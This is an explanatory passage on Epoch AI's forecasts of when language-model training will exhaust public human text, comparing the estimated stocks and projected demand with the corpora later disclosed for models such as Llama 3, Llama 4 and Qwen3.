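The paper's prediction of demand was nearly right. Its median dates for datasets to reach the high-quality stock were early 2024 and mid-2024, and datasets reached it between those dates, in March or April. This result does not depend much on the exact size of the stock. By the spring of 2025, developers had disclosed corpora of more than 30 trillion tokens, so they would have reached even the top of the paper's 90% interval, 17 trillion words or about 21 trillion tokens, before 2026.

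The compute-based projection accounts for most of the forecast's accuracy. Growth from 2 trillion words at the historical rate gives only 4.4 trillion by April 2024, a little over a third of Llama 3's corpus. The compute-based projection gave early 2024 as the median date for a dataset of 9 trillion words. Training on that many words takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP under the compute-optimal rule. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with the same amount of compute but did not release it until July.

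That agreement is partly luck, since one model does not establish a trend, and the first models to pass the 2022 limit did so by training on more tokens than was compute-optimal. According to Epoch AI, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a fifth as much. The compute-optimal corpus for that budget is about 5 trillion tokens. Meta used three times as many, and the 2022 paper did not account for such overtraining.

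The estimate of the stock was too low. Llama 3's 12 trillion words exceeded the central estimate but not the interval's upper bound of 17 trillion, so Llama 3 alone doesn't prove that the whole interval was wrong. The following year's corpora were well above that bound, with no sign that their developers had run out of usable text.

The predicted slowdown did not happen. If the largest corpus had grown only as fast as the stock of text, by 4–5% a year, it would have gone from about 9.6 trillion words in spring 2024 to about 10 trillion a year later. The largest disclosed corpora of spring 2025 held more than 24 trillion words at the same conversion rate. The prediction that high-quality text would run out before 2026 was therefore wrong, even though developers were using as much text by then as forecast.

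## June 2024: the date moves to between 2026 and 2032

On 6 June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch moved their forecast of the date when human text would be fully used to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Seven weeks earlier, Meta had announced a corpus larger than the 2022 estimate of all high-quality text. Their 2022 summary had forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed version for that July's International Conference on Machine Learning, gave the same 2026 to 2032 window.

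The new model still compares a stock of text with growing demand. But it now starts with all the text on the searchable web and reduces that total to an effective stock, rather than dividing text into high and low quality.

### Counting the searchable web

The stock covers the indexed web, meaning the pages that a search engine lists. Villalobos and colleagues calculated the number of tokens in year y as

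S(y) = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − 2024)

where N is the number of pages, B the average amount of plain text per page in bytes, T the number of tokens per byte and g the annual growth rate.

The researchers estimated the number of pages in Google's index from its search results. They chose 100 words, measured the share of RefinedWeb's documents that contained each one, and looked up how many pages Google reported for it. For example, if 1% of RefinedWeb's documents contain a word and Google reports 2.5 billion pages with it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. That was also the median of the 100 estimates, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The result depends heavily on how Google reports its counts. Google's ordinary search page showed about half as many results as the programming interface the researchers used.

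Pages in Common Crawl averaged about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These rounded figures give about 440 trillion tokens, but the published estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. That estimate comes from a simulation that draws each input from a range. The range for bytes per token, 2 to 5, extends further below 4 than above it. Fewer bytes per token mean more tokens, which probably explains the higher estimate.

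The paper also estimates several other stocks, all before any filtering:

| Stock | Trillion tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

The main text puts Common Crawl at over 250 billion pages, the same number as in Google's index, but an appendix lists only 75 billion unique addresses. The smaller number fits the table, since 75 billion pages at 7,000 bytes each come to about 131 trillion tokens. About three-quarters of the estimated stock is therefore outside Common Crawl, which most open datasets use, and developers would have to collect it themselves.

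The authors calculated the figure for the whole web differently. They used statistics on large platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, then adjusted this amount for the number of internet users in each other year and added up the years. The total includes private and closed platforms, so they used it only as an upper bound on the indexed web.

The growth rate g was hard to estimate because Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade even though people were publishing new pages. One possible reason is that old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, since studies found that 2–16% of links break each year. Google may also deliberately limit the size of its index. The authors settled on a range of 0–10% a year, and varying g within it moves the date of full use by only about half a year.

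### From raw text to effective stock

Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10–40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. The lower end matches a 2023 experiment in which Marion and colleagues filtered part of Common Crawl down to 20% of its original size. They then scored each document by how well a language model could predict it, and used the scores to remove half of the filtered text, leaving 10% of the original. A model trained on that 10% did better than one trained on all the filtered text.

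The authors took Muennighoff and colleagues' results to mean that repeated training could make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. They lowered the top of the range to 5 because reaching 15 would take a very large and wasteful number of passes over the data, while developers typically made between one and four.

Keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens leaves 102 trillion. Repeating the data raises that to 306 trillion if repetition triples its value, and to 510 trillion at the maximum factor of 5. The published central estimate of the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The paper's other figure, about 400 trillion, is the stock in 2028, when the projected dataset reaches that size. Growth of 5% a year would take 300 trillion to about 365 trillion by then, which accounts for most of the difference.

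Combining the lowest value of every input gives 39 trillion tokens, and combining the highest gives 4,200 trillion. The published interval is narrower because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, more than half of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages in Google's index.

### Two projections of demand

The first projection continues the past trend. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of dataset size for about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year (0.38 orders of magnitude), with a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 3-fold. The projection starts from 10 trillion tokens in 2024.

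The second projection uses compute. As in 2022, the authors assumed 20 tokens per parameter, so that a training run of C FLOP uses

D = √((20/6) × C)

tokens. They took future values of C from Epoch's 2022 simulations, some of which had spending on compute rising to 1% of the world's economic output. The formula also gave a check on the starting point. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, whose developers did not disclose their datasets, each took an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That implies about 13 trillion tokens, close to the 10 trillion in the first projection.

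The table shows the results of both methods in trillions of tokens. The last column is based on a simple fourfold increase in compute each year from GPT-4's level, instead of the simulations.

| Year | Past trend | Compute-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 13 |
| 2025 | 24 | 26 |
| 2026 | 58 | 52 |
| 2027 | 138 | 103 |
| 2028 | 332 | 207 |
| 2029 | 796 | 413 |

Projected datasets grow faster under the past trend, at 2.4-fold a year, than under compute-optimal training, where they only double when compute quadruples. Both projections can be right only if developers overtrain more each year. With the compute in this example, a model trained on 332 trillion tokens in 2028 would have about 52 tokens per parameter, more than two and a half times the compute-optimal ratio.

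For the final forecast, Villalobos and colleagues gave each projection a probability of one half. This keeps the full spread of both projections, unlike averaging the two dataset sizes, so the combined forecast is wider when the projections differ.

### The predicted dates

The past trend passes 300 trillion tokens in 2028, which is also the median of the combined forecast. Villalobos and colleagues gave 2026 to 2032 as an 80% interval. In the introduction, they made the stronger claim that public human text "cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade", which doesn't fit an interval extending to 2032. The 80% interval is better to score because it has a stated probability.

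The paper also estimates that there is enough text for a compute-optimal training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which it expected in 2028. The formula gives 408 trillion tokens for a run of that size, and the model would have about 20 trillion parameters. With fourfold annual growth, however, compute does not reach this level until 2029. The paper's comparison of training policies, which uses only the compute-based projection, has dates as late as 2030. The median of 2028 therefore depends largely on the past trend in dataset size.

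The two sides of the comparison also count tokens differently. The paper defines dataset size as distinct tokens and warns against confusing it with the number of tokens a model processes in training, but the effective stock of 300 trillion includes repetition. Without repetition, the filtered stock is about 100 trillion tokens, and a dataset following the past trend would reach that size between 2026 and 2027. After that, developers could process 300 trillion tokens only by training on the same text about three times. By this count, new text would run short a year or more before the published median.

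### How overtraining brings the date forward

Overtraining uses up the stock with less compute. A developer who raises the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold, at the same compute, needs √5 times as much text, or about 2.2 times. Each of the models below would process 300 trillion tokens:

| Training | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | FLOP | Predicted year of full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
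| Compute-optimal | 20 | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2028 |
| Overtrained 5 times | 100 | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10^27 | 2027 |
| Overtrained 100 times | 2,000 | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2025 |

Villalobos and colleagues chose these ratios with a simple model of a developer's profit. The developer picks the model size N, the dataset size D and a price P per token of output to maximize

I × (P − 2N) − 6 × N × D

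where I is the number of tokens that customers buy. Generating each one takes about 2N FLOP, and training takes 6ND, so the formula is revenue minus the costs of running and training the model, all in units of compute. The total compute for training and running the model is fixed. Demand depends on quality and price:

I = I₀ × L^(−r) × P^(−h)

Here I₀ sets the overall scale of demand, and L is how far the model's loss is above the lowest possible level. A higher r means customers care more about quality, and a higher h means they care more about price.

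With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable policy is close to compute-optimal. With r = 7 and h = 2, the most profitable policy is to overtrain by a factor of about five. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, the most profitable amount of overtraining increases with the budget and reaches a factor of about 100 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The authors did not measure r or h from sales, and they left out the cost of collecting data. They called fivefold overtraining a reasonable choice, but the model mainly shows how much the answer depends on customers' behavior.

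The 2025 date was therefore a scenario, not the main forecast. Meta had overtrained the smallest Llama 3 model by a factor of almost 100, but the 70-billion-parameter version by only about ten. Overtraining costs more in large models, so developers usually overtrain them less. To use the full stock by 2025, a developer would have had to overtrain a model with five times GPT-4's compute as heavily as Meta overtrained its smallest one. The paper's conclusion says only that overtraining could bring the date forward by one or two years.

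### How much the date depends on the inputs

Epoch AI has since published faster growth rates for datasets. Its page on dataset trends gives 3.7-fold a year for language models, and its 2025 report on AI in 2030 gives 2.7-fold for general-purpose training. The table shows how these and other values change the past-trend projection when one input is changed at a time. The central case assumes a starting corpus of 10 trillion tokens growing 2.4-fold a year and a stock of 300 trillion growing 5% a year.

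| Change to the central case | Years from 2024 to full use |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| Stock of 100 trillion tokens | 2.8 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion tokens | 5.6 |
| Starting corpus of 15 trillion tokens, as for Llama 3 | 3.6 |
| Datasets grow 1.7-fold a year, as in the 2022 paper | 7.1 |
| Datasets grow 1.9-fold a year | 5.7 |
| Datasets grow 2.7-fold a year | 3.6 |
| Datasets grow 3.7-fold a year | 2.7 |

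At the 2022 growth rate, AI training would have used the full stock of text in 2031. The faster rate in the new paper moved that date about three years earlier, which partly offset the effect of the much larger stock.

Every case in the table assumes that growth continues at a steady rate until the stock is used up. Villalobos and colleagues warned that limits on electricity, chips or money could slow the growth of compute, and with it the demand for text. *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster* (O'Brien, 2024), an Associated Press report on the paper, quoted a more basic objection from Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto. He said developers do not necessarily need ever larger models, since they can also build more capable systems by training models for specific tasks.

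### Private text, images and video

The central estimate leaves out private text, although there may be more of it than public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit each held, then divided each amount by the platform's share of web traffic to get a total for all closed platforms. The results ranged from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion.

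Messaging apps could add at least another quadrillion tokens. This estimate is based on 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps, averaging 5.66 words each, which the paper converts to 4.5 tokens. The conversion multiplies by 0.8 words per token when it should divide, so the average message is actually about 7 tokens. Correcting this raises the flow from the published 165 trillion tokens a year to about 260 trillion.

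Neither figure affects the main forecast, because the authors thought companies were unlikely to use private messages on a large scale. Training on them would seriously violate users' privacy and invite legal challenges. The messages are also split among several competing companies, so no single training run could include all of them.

The estimate for video has a larger discrepancy. Users upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, and the paper counts each second as 30 text tokens. Ten years of uploads at that rate would be 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. Since YouTube has about 7% of internet traffic, the paper's inputs imply about 4,300 trillion tokens for all video, three times the number in its table.

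If video were as useful for training as web text, the corrected amount would delay full use by almost three years, and the published amount by about a year and a half. That weakens the paper's claim that images and video would not significantly change its results. But the authors considered 30 tokens per second an upper bound, and much of the useful content in a video may be speech, which amounts to no more than 4 or 5 tokens per second.

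### What the authors expected after full use

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to have adopted other sources of data by the time human text ran out, so they did not predict that AI progress would stop then.

"Will we run out of data?" described AI-generated text as one of the most promising ways to add training data beyond human text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, but quality was a problem. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing, although mixing in human text reduces this loss. Synthetic data had worked best where a computer can check the answer, as in games, mathematics and programming. The paper left open whether this success would extend to ordinary language.

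A second possibility was transfer learning, in which training on one kind of data improves performance on another. Scientific fields such as genomics produce far more data than the web does, but nobody had shown that training on that data would help a language model.

The third was better data efficiency. Epoch had earlier found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.8). Part of this gain came from learning more from each token, and Villalobos and colleagues thought the improvement might be fast enough to make up for the lack of new text. They did not know how large that part was, so their optimism had less quantitative support than their forecast date.

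They were more doubtful about paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, which is comparable to the unfiltered contents of Common Crawl. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

The paper estimated that undertraining (enlarging models without adding text) could also sustain progress for another three to six years, at a declining rate. Developers would need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to get its full benefit.

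Villalobos and colleagues were also optimistic for an economic reason. Leading laboratories had spent far more on compute than on data, and a data shortage would push them to redirect money toward data and more efficient methods.

The paper cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of a 10% chance that a lack of data could cause the scaling of AI systems to stagnate. He gave it almost a year before the new forecast, in The New York Times' podcast episode *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023). On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei also named running out of data as a practical problem that could halt scaling, but he did not expect it to happen. The 10% estimate is compatible with a high probability that developers will have used all the public text by 2032, because they could still find other ways to scale.

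### Data compared with other limits

Two months after the paper, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* compared data with three other possible limits on training:

| Limit | Largest training run possible by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (unavoidable delays within a training run) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

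The August report estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens after deduplication, some 30 times the largest known training corpus. Under the compute-optimal rule, making both the dataset and the model 30 times larger takes 900 times as much compute, which the report put at up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP. If compute continued to grow fourfold a year, developers would reach this "data wall" for text in about five years, around 2029. This calculation does not adjust for quality or repetition. In the June paper, those two adjustments partly cancel, so the similar dates do not independently confirm each other.

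Beyond text, Epoch AI counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which would add roughly 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. After allowing for uncertainty about quality and repetition, it estimated all human data at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. The upper figure is generous because it can be reached with, for example, ten passes over the data, whereas the June paper had capped the value of repetition at five times the original text.

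The August report concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030 and that power would be the first limit. Power would be the first limit only if images and video were useful substitutes for text. A compute-optimal run of this size needs about 816 trillion tokens, well above the estimate for the whole indexed web. With text alone, data would limit training to 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half the compute that Epoch AI expected the power supply to allow.

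## April 2024 to spring 2025: corpora double to more than 30 trillion tokens

In April 2024, Meta announced that Llama 3's corpus contained 15 trillion tokens. For almost a year afterward, other developers disclosed corpora that were at most slightly larger. In April 2025, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba each announced a corpus of more than 30 trillion tokens. This put the largest disclosed corpora ahead of the 2024 forecast, but both included material other than human text.

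| Model | Developer | Release | Trillion tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 | Text, about half of it general knowledge |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 | Text in 29 languages |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 | Text |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | More than 30 | Text in 200 languages, images and video |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | Text in 119 languages, some of it from PDFs and some written by models |

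The two largest figures come from Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). The others come from Epoch AI's table of models, which rounds Llama 3.1's corpus to 16 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Dividing that by 6 × 405 billion gives 15.6 trillion tokens.

Most developers stayed well below these totals. Ten of the 16 language models that Epoch AI's table lists from May 2024 to March 2025 had datasets of 10 trillion tokens or less. A shortage of raw text does not explain the smaller datasets. Villalobos and colleagues cite RedPajama-Data-v2, an open dataset of 30 trillion tokens that Together AI released in 2023, well before any developer disclosed training on that much.

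### What the totals count

Meta has published three different token counts for Llama 4. Its announcement gives more than 30 trillion for the overall data mixture. Its model card, quoted in the *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives about 40 trillion for one model, Scout, and about 22 trillion for another, Maverick. Most likely, 30 trillion is the size of the collection, while 40 and 22 trillion are the numbers of tokens each model processed. Scout would then have processed some of the collection more than once, unless the collection was much larger than 30 trillion tokens, and Maverick would have processed only part of it.

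Epoch AI's table lists a dataset of 30 trillion tokens for every Llama 4 model, but its compute estimates are consistent with the model card. Scout uses 17 billion parameters for each token and took an estimated 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which implies about 40 trillion training tokens.

Some developers report both how many tokens they prepared and how many they used in training. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee AI prepared a mix of 20 trillion tokens for its largest model and trained it on 17 trillion of them.

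Llama 4's total is harder to compare with a stock of text because it includes images and video, and Meta does not give their share. Villalobos and colleagues counted an image as about 30 text tokens, but noted that the software that prepares images for a model often turns each one into hundreds of tokens. If 5 trillion of Llama 4's tokens came from images at 300 tokens each, they would equal half a trillion text tokens under the forecast's conversion.

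Much of the growth from Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens to Llama 4's 30 trillion came from languages other than English. Meta reported ten times as many multilingual tokens as in Llama 3, where they made up 5–8% of the corpus, or roughly 0.8 to 1.2 trillion. Llama 4 would therefore have 8 to 12 trillion, and the increase would account for between half and three-quarters of the growth.

This text counts toward the forecast's stock, which covers the web in all languages. Only about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, so a developer who trained mainly on English left more than half the archive unused. The stock of text in other languages may also be larger than the forecast assumed. Villalobos and colleagues cite another estimate that only 20% of web content is in English, and calculated that the whole web could therefore be up to 2.25 times larger than their figure.

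Llama 4 also drew on text outside the forecast's central estimate. Meta excluded data from its own products when it trained Llama 2, but Stanford CRFM quotes the company as saying it used public Facebook and Instagram posts for Llama 4, along with people's conversations with its chatbot. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook held about 100 trillion tokens and Instagram about 8 trillion, including non-public posts, which Meta says it does not train on.

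The amount of text in a token also varies by tokenizer. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that common tokenizers give similar counts, but their range is 0.2 to 0.5 tokens per byte, which means 100 terabytes of text could be 20 to 50 trillion tokens. Differences between tokenizers tend to be small for English and larger for languages that a tokenizer handles poorly, so they matter more for a corpus in 119 languages than for Llama 3's.

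### How much of Qwen3's corpus is public human text

The Qwen team describes 36 trillion tokens as the size of its dataset, but the number also matches the total its models processed over three training stages, which used over 30 trillion tokens, about 5 trillion and hundreds of billions. The team increased the proportion of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text in the second stage, so it may have reused text from the first. If the later stages added no new text, the dataset had only about 30 trillion distinct tokens.

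The first stage could also include repeated text. The team labeled over 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety, which suggests that it had at least that much text to choose from. But it used the labels to filter the text, so it may have discarded some and repeated the best of what remained.

The report is vaguer about how much of the text people wrote. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate "trillions" of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. Taken literally, "trillions" means at least 2 trillion. The total is probably less than 10 trillion, since Alibaba would have had reason to mention a larger figure, but it could be higher. Arcee's 20-trillion-token mix included over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, and the same proportion of Qwen3's corpus would be more than 14 trillion.

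Text from PDFs is harder to classify as human or synthetic. One Qwen model extracted text from the documents and another refined it, producing trillions more tokens. People presumably wrote most of the originals, but the models may have changed the wording. The amount is plausible, since FinePDFs, an open dataset cited in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (2026), has 3 trillion tokens from PDFs.

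Alibaba does not say where the documents came from, so some may not have been public. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the company zero points on disclosure of how it acquired its data. The forecast's estimate of the stock may also undercount the text in public PDFs, because it assumes 7,000 bytes of text per web page, and a book or long report in PDF form has far more.

The table shows how much public human text would remain under generous and strict assumptions, taking "trillions" to mean between 2 and 9 trillion:

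| Trillion tokens | Generous | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Total processed | 36 | 36 |
| Repeats in the later stages | 0 | −6 |
| Model-written text | −2 | −9 |
| PDF text that was not public | 0 | −9 |
| Public human text | 34 | 12 |

The true amount could be lower than the strict figure, because the first stage may have included repeated text or other private sources. If all the PDF text was public, the strict figure rises to 21 trillion. Qwen3 may therefore have used more than twice as much public human text as Llama 3, or slightly less than Llama 3. The disclosures are not detailed enough to determine which, so Qwen3's total does not establish that the use of human text doubled in a year.

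### Ahead of the 2024 trajectory

The forecast's past-trend projection started from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and grew 2.4-fold a year, reaching 24 trillion in 2025. Qwen3's training total was 50% higher than the 2025 figure, which put it between five and six months ahead of the projection at that growth rate. Llama 4's training mixture was at least 25% larger than the 2025 figure.

Qwen3 was ahead of the projection whether the projection starts in January or June 2024, but the size of its lead depends on which is used. If the 10 trillion tokens refer to June, when the paper came out, the projection reaches about 22 trillion by the end of April 2025. If they refer to January, it reaches 32 trillion.

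The largest disclosed corpus exceeded the forecast because the forecast started too low, although its growth rate was almost exactly right. The largest disclosed corpus grew 2.4-fold in just over a year, from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues knew of Llama 3's corpus but started from a lower, rounder figure that they considered typical of the largest datasets. Starting from 15 trillion would have given a forecast of exactly 36 trillion for 2025.

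Two points a year apart are weak evidence for a trend, especially when growth between them was uneven. The record rose by only a fifth between April and September 2024, then doubled in April 2025. Both developers that passed 30 trillion tokens had also added material other than ordinary web text. If 12 trillion of Qwen3's tokens were repeated, synthetic or private, its public human text would only have matched the projected 24 trillion.

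As of spring 2025, the forecast of demand had been fairly accurate for total tokens, but the evidence for human text was inconclusive. The predicted date for running out of text was still untested. If the effective stock had grown 5% a year, it would have been about 315 trillion tokens, and Qwen3's corpus was about 11% of that. Even at the bottom of the forecast's 90% interval, about 100 trillion tokens, the corpus was only a little over a third of the stock.

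### Overtraining without full use in 2025

In the 2024 paper's most extreme scenario, developers would overtrain their largest models by a factor of 100 and use the whole stock of human text in 2025. By spring 2025, some disclosed models had approached or passed this ratio, but none had processed close to 300 trillion tokens.

The table compares each model's training tokens per parameter with the compute-optimal rule of 20. The table counts only the parameters a model uses for each token. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

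| Model | Tokens processed | Tokens per active parameter | Overtraining factor | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 2 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18 trillion | 250 | 13 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15 trillion | 405 | 20 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 30 trillion | 104 | 5 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 2,350 | 118 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 36 trillion | 1,640 | 82 | 4.8 × 10^24 |

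Scout exceeded the scenario's ratio of tokens to active parameters, but with far less compute than training on 300 trillion tokens would need. At the scenario's ratio, that takes 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 66 times the compute Scout's training run used. If all 109 billion of Scout's parameters are counted, not only the active ones, Meta overtrained it by a factor of 18.

Behemoth, which Meta was still training when it announced Llama 4, had the most compute in the table. Its overtraining was close to the fivefold level that Villalobos and colleagues considered reasonable, at which the stock of human text would be fully used in 2027. Even if Meta had overtrained Behemoth by a factor of 100 with the same compute, it would have needed about 130 trillion tokens, less than half of the stock.

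Overtraining also explains how corpora could exceed the forecast while compute fell short of it. The simple compute projection, which assumes fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's level, gives 2 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025, almost four times Behemoth's compute. Under the compute-optimal rule, Behemoth would have been trained on only 13 trillion tokens.

Developers accept the extra demand for text because a smaller model trained on more of it can roughly match a larger one and costs much less to run, as two of Alibaba's models show. Qwen3-32B has less than half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B but was trained on twice as much text, so the two took similar amounts of compute to train. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the smaller model scored 72.1% on a set of programming tests, compared with 65.9% for the larger one. On the MMLU exam questions, the smaller model scored 83.6% and the larger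 one 86.1%. Alibaba had also changed the design and the mix of text, so the extra tokens may not fully explain the smaller model's performance.

The 2025 scenario did not happen among developers who disclosed their training totals, but undisclosed training runs could have come closer to using all the available human text.

### Three estimates of past growth

Epoch AI has published three growth rates for language datasets, and each gives a different date by which a dataset would use the entire stock of text. The table starts from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 and assumes that the stock grows by 5% a year. The 100 trillion token figure is the filtered stock without repetition, and the 300 trillion token figure is the effective stock.

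| Annual growth | Source | Models counted | Reaches 100 trillion | Reaches 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | Villalobos and colleagues | About 80 large language models, 2010 to 2024 | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| 2.7-fold | Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* | Frontier language models | June 2026 | August 2027 |
| 3.7-fold | Epoch AI's page on dataset trends | Language models since 2010 | March 2026 | January 2027 |

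The rates probably differ mainly because they are based on different sets of models. The table on the trends page includes more than 20 models from 2015 to 2020 that researchers trained on 2 million words or fewer, often to compare designs on a small standard dataset, but no such models after 2020. As small datasets disappear from the sample, the average size rises faster than the size of the largest dataset. The 3.7-fold rate may therefore describe the typical language model, while the 2.7-fold rate describes frontier models, which matter more for predicting when AI will run out of human text.

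The measured growth rate also depends heavily on the starting date. Villalobos and Ho (2022), in *Trends in training dataset sizes*, found that language datasets had grown by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6-fold. They also noticed a possible break around 2014 or 2015, after which datasets became much larger, but warned that their small sample might explain it. In newer data, growth averaged 4.6-fold a year between OpenAI's GPT-1, trained on a billion words in 2018, and Qwen3, but 2.5-fold a year when measured from GPT-3 in 2020.

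Inconsistent units add a smaller error. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, gives the unit for language as words in one place and tokens in another. Epoch AI's table also mixes the two, for example in its entries for DBRX and Llama 3. Even if every early entry were in words and every recent one in tokens, the change of unit would add about 2% a year to the growth since 2010, far too little to explain the gap between 2.4-fold and 3.7-fold.

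The rate of 2.7-fold is within the 2024 paper's 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 3-fold, but 3.7-fold is above it. The choice of rate makes little difference to the forecast, because the dates for using 300 trillion tokens span only 11 months and all three fall within the forecast's window of 2026 to 2032.

All three dates assume that growth continues, which Epoch AI doubted in 2025. *AI in 2030* suggested that developers might move compute toward training models to reason, which needs much less human-written text, so datasets of human text might grow more slowly. Disclosed corpora stopped growing soon after Qwen3, so by late 2026 none had reached 100 trillion tokens of distinct human text.

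## December 2024 to 2026: the claims that "peak data" has arrived

At the end of 2024, the largest training corpus any developer had disclosed was Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens. That was less than 4% of the text Villalobos and colleagues estimated was on the indexed web, and less than a fifth of what they thought would remain after filtering. Even so, two prominent people in AI said publicly, within a month of each other, that the supply of human data had peaked or was gone.

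### What Sutskever, Musk and Raphael said

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, argued at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference on 13 December 2024 that pretraining in its current form would end, because compute keeps growing but data does not. He said there is only one internet, and compared data to fossil fuel. The Verge, in an account reposted by Low (2024), quoted him as saying "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more", though he also thought existing data could take AI further.

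Transcriptions of the talk differ on whether Sutskever said data had peaked or run out. CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* also quotes him as saying that the field had "hit peak data", but Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* has "now we've run out". A supply peaks when it stops growing, which can happen long before it is used up. The weaker wording, "peak data", appears in two of the three versions and fits better with his remark about existing data. He based his argument on the contrast between compute and data but gave no figure for either.

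Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, went further in an interview streamed on X on 8 January 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and had done so "basically last year". In a longer quotation in Nairametrics (2025), he included the entire internet, all books ever written and all interesting videos. He gave no figures. Taken literally, the claim goes far beyond the disclosed training data, because a corpus of 18 trillion tokens would have to grow 28-fold to match the indexed web, before counting any video.

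Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of Goldman Sachs, said "We've already run out of data" on the bank's podcast. According to the transcript of Goldman Sachs' *AI Exchanges* (2025), recorded on 25 September, his evidence was a popular hypothesis that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had kept its costs low by training on the output of another company's model. If so, DeepSeek may have been saving money rather than running short of data, since its V3 model used 15 trillion tokens, half the size of a web dataset that anyone could download. Raphael did not expect a serious constraint, because computers can generate more data and companies hold a lot of unused data.

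These remarks combine the claim that the web no longer grows fast enough to keep up with compute with the claim that developers have already used all the text they can get. Listeners often also infer that more text would no longer improve the models.

### Whether the web grows fast enough

The web grows too slowly to keep pace with training. At 3% a year, the rate Kim and colleagues use, the indexed web gains about 15 trillion tokens annually, and perhaps 3 trillion of those would survive filtering. The largest disclosed training corpus grew by 18 trillion tokens between September 2024 and April 2025.

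Some of the new text also comes from models. According to notes published by an attendee, gdymind, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean warned in a Q&A at NeurIPS in December 2025 that text from weaker models has spread online and can make a new model worse, so Google spends much effort on filtering. The supply of human text may therefore be growing more slowly than the web.

Both of Epoch's forecasts, however, had already assumed before December 2024 that the stock of human text would grow slowly. Slow growth limits developers only when their corpora approach the size of the stock, and no disclosed corpus had done so.

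The comparison with fossil fuel also exaggerates the problem, because burning oil destroys it, while a developer can train on the same text about four times with little loss of benefit.

### Whether developers had used all they could get

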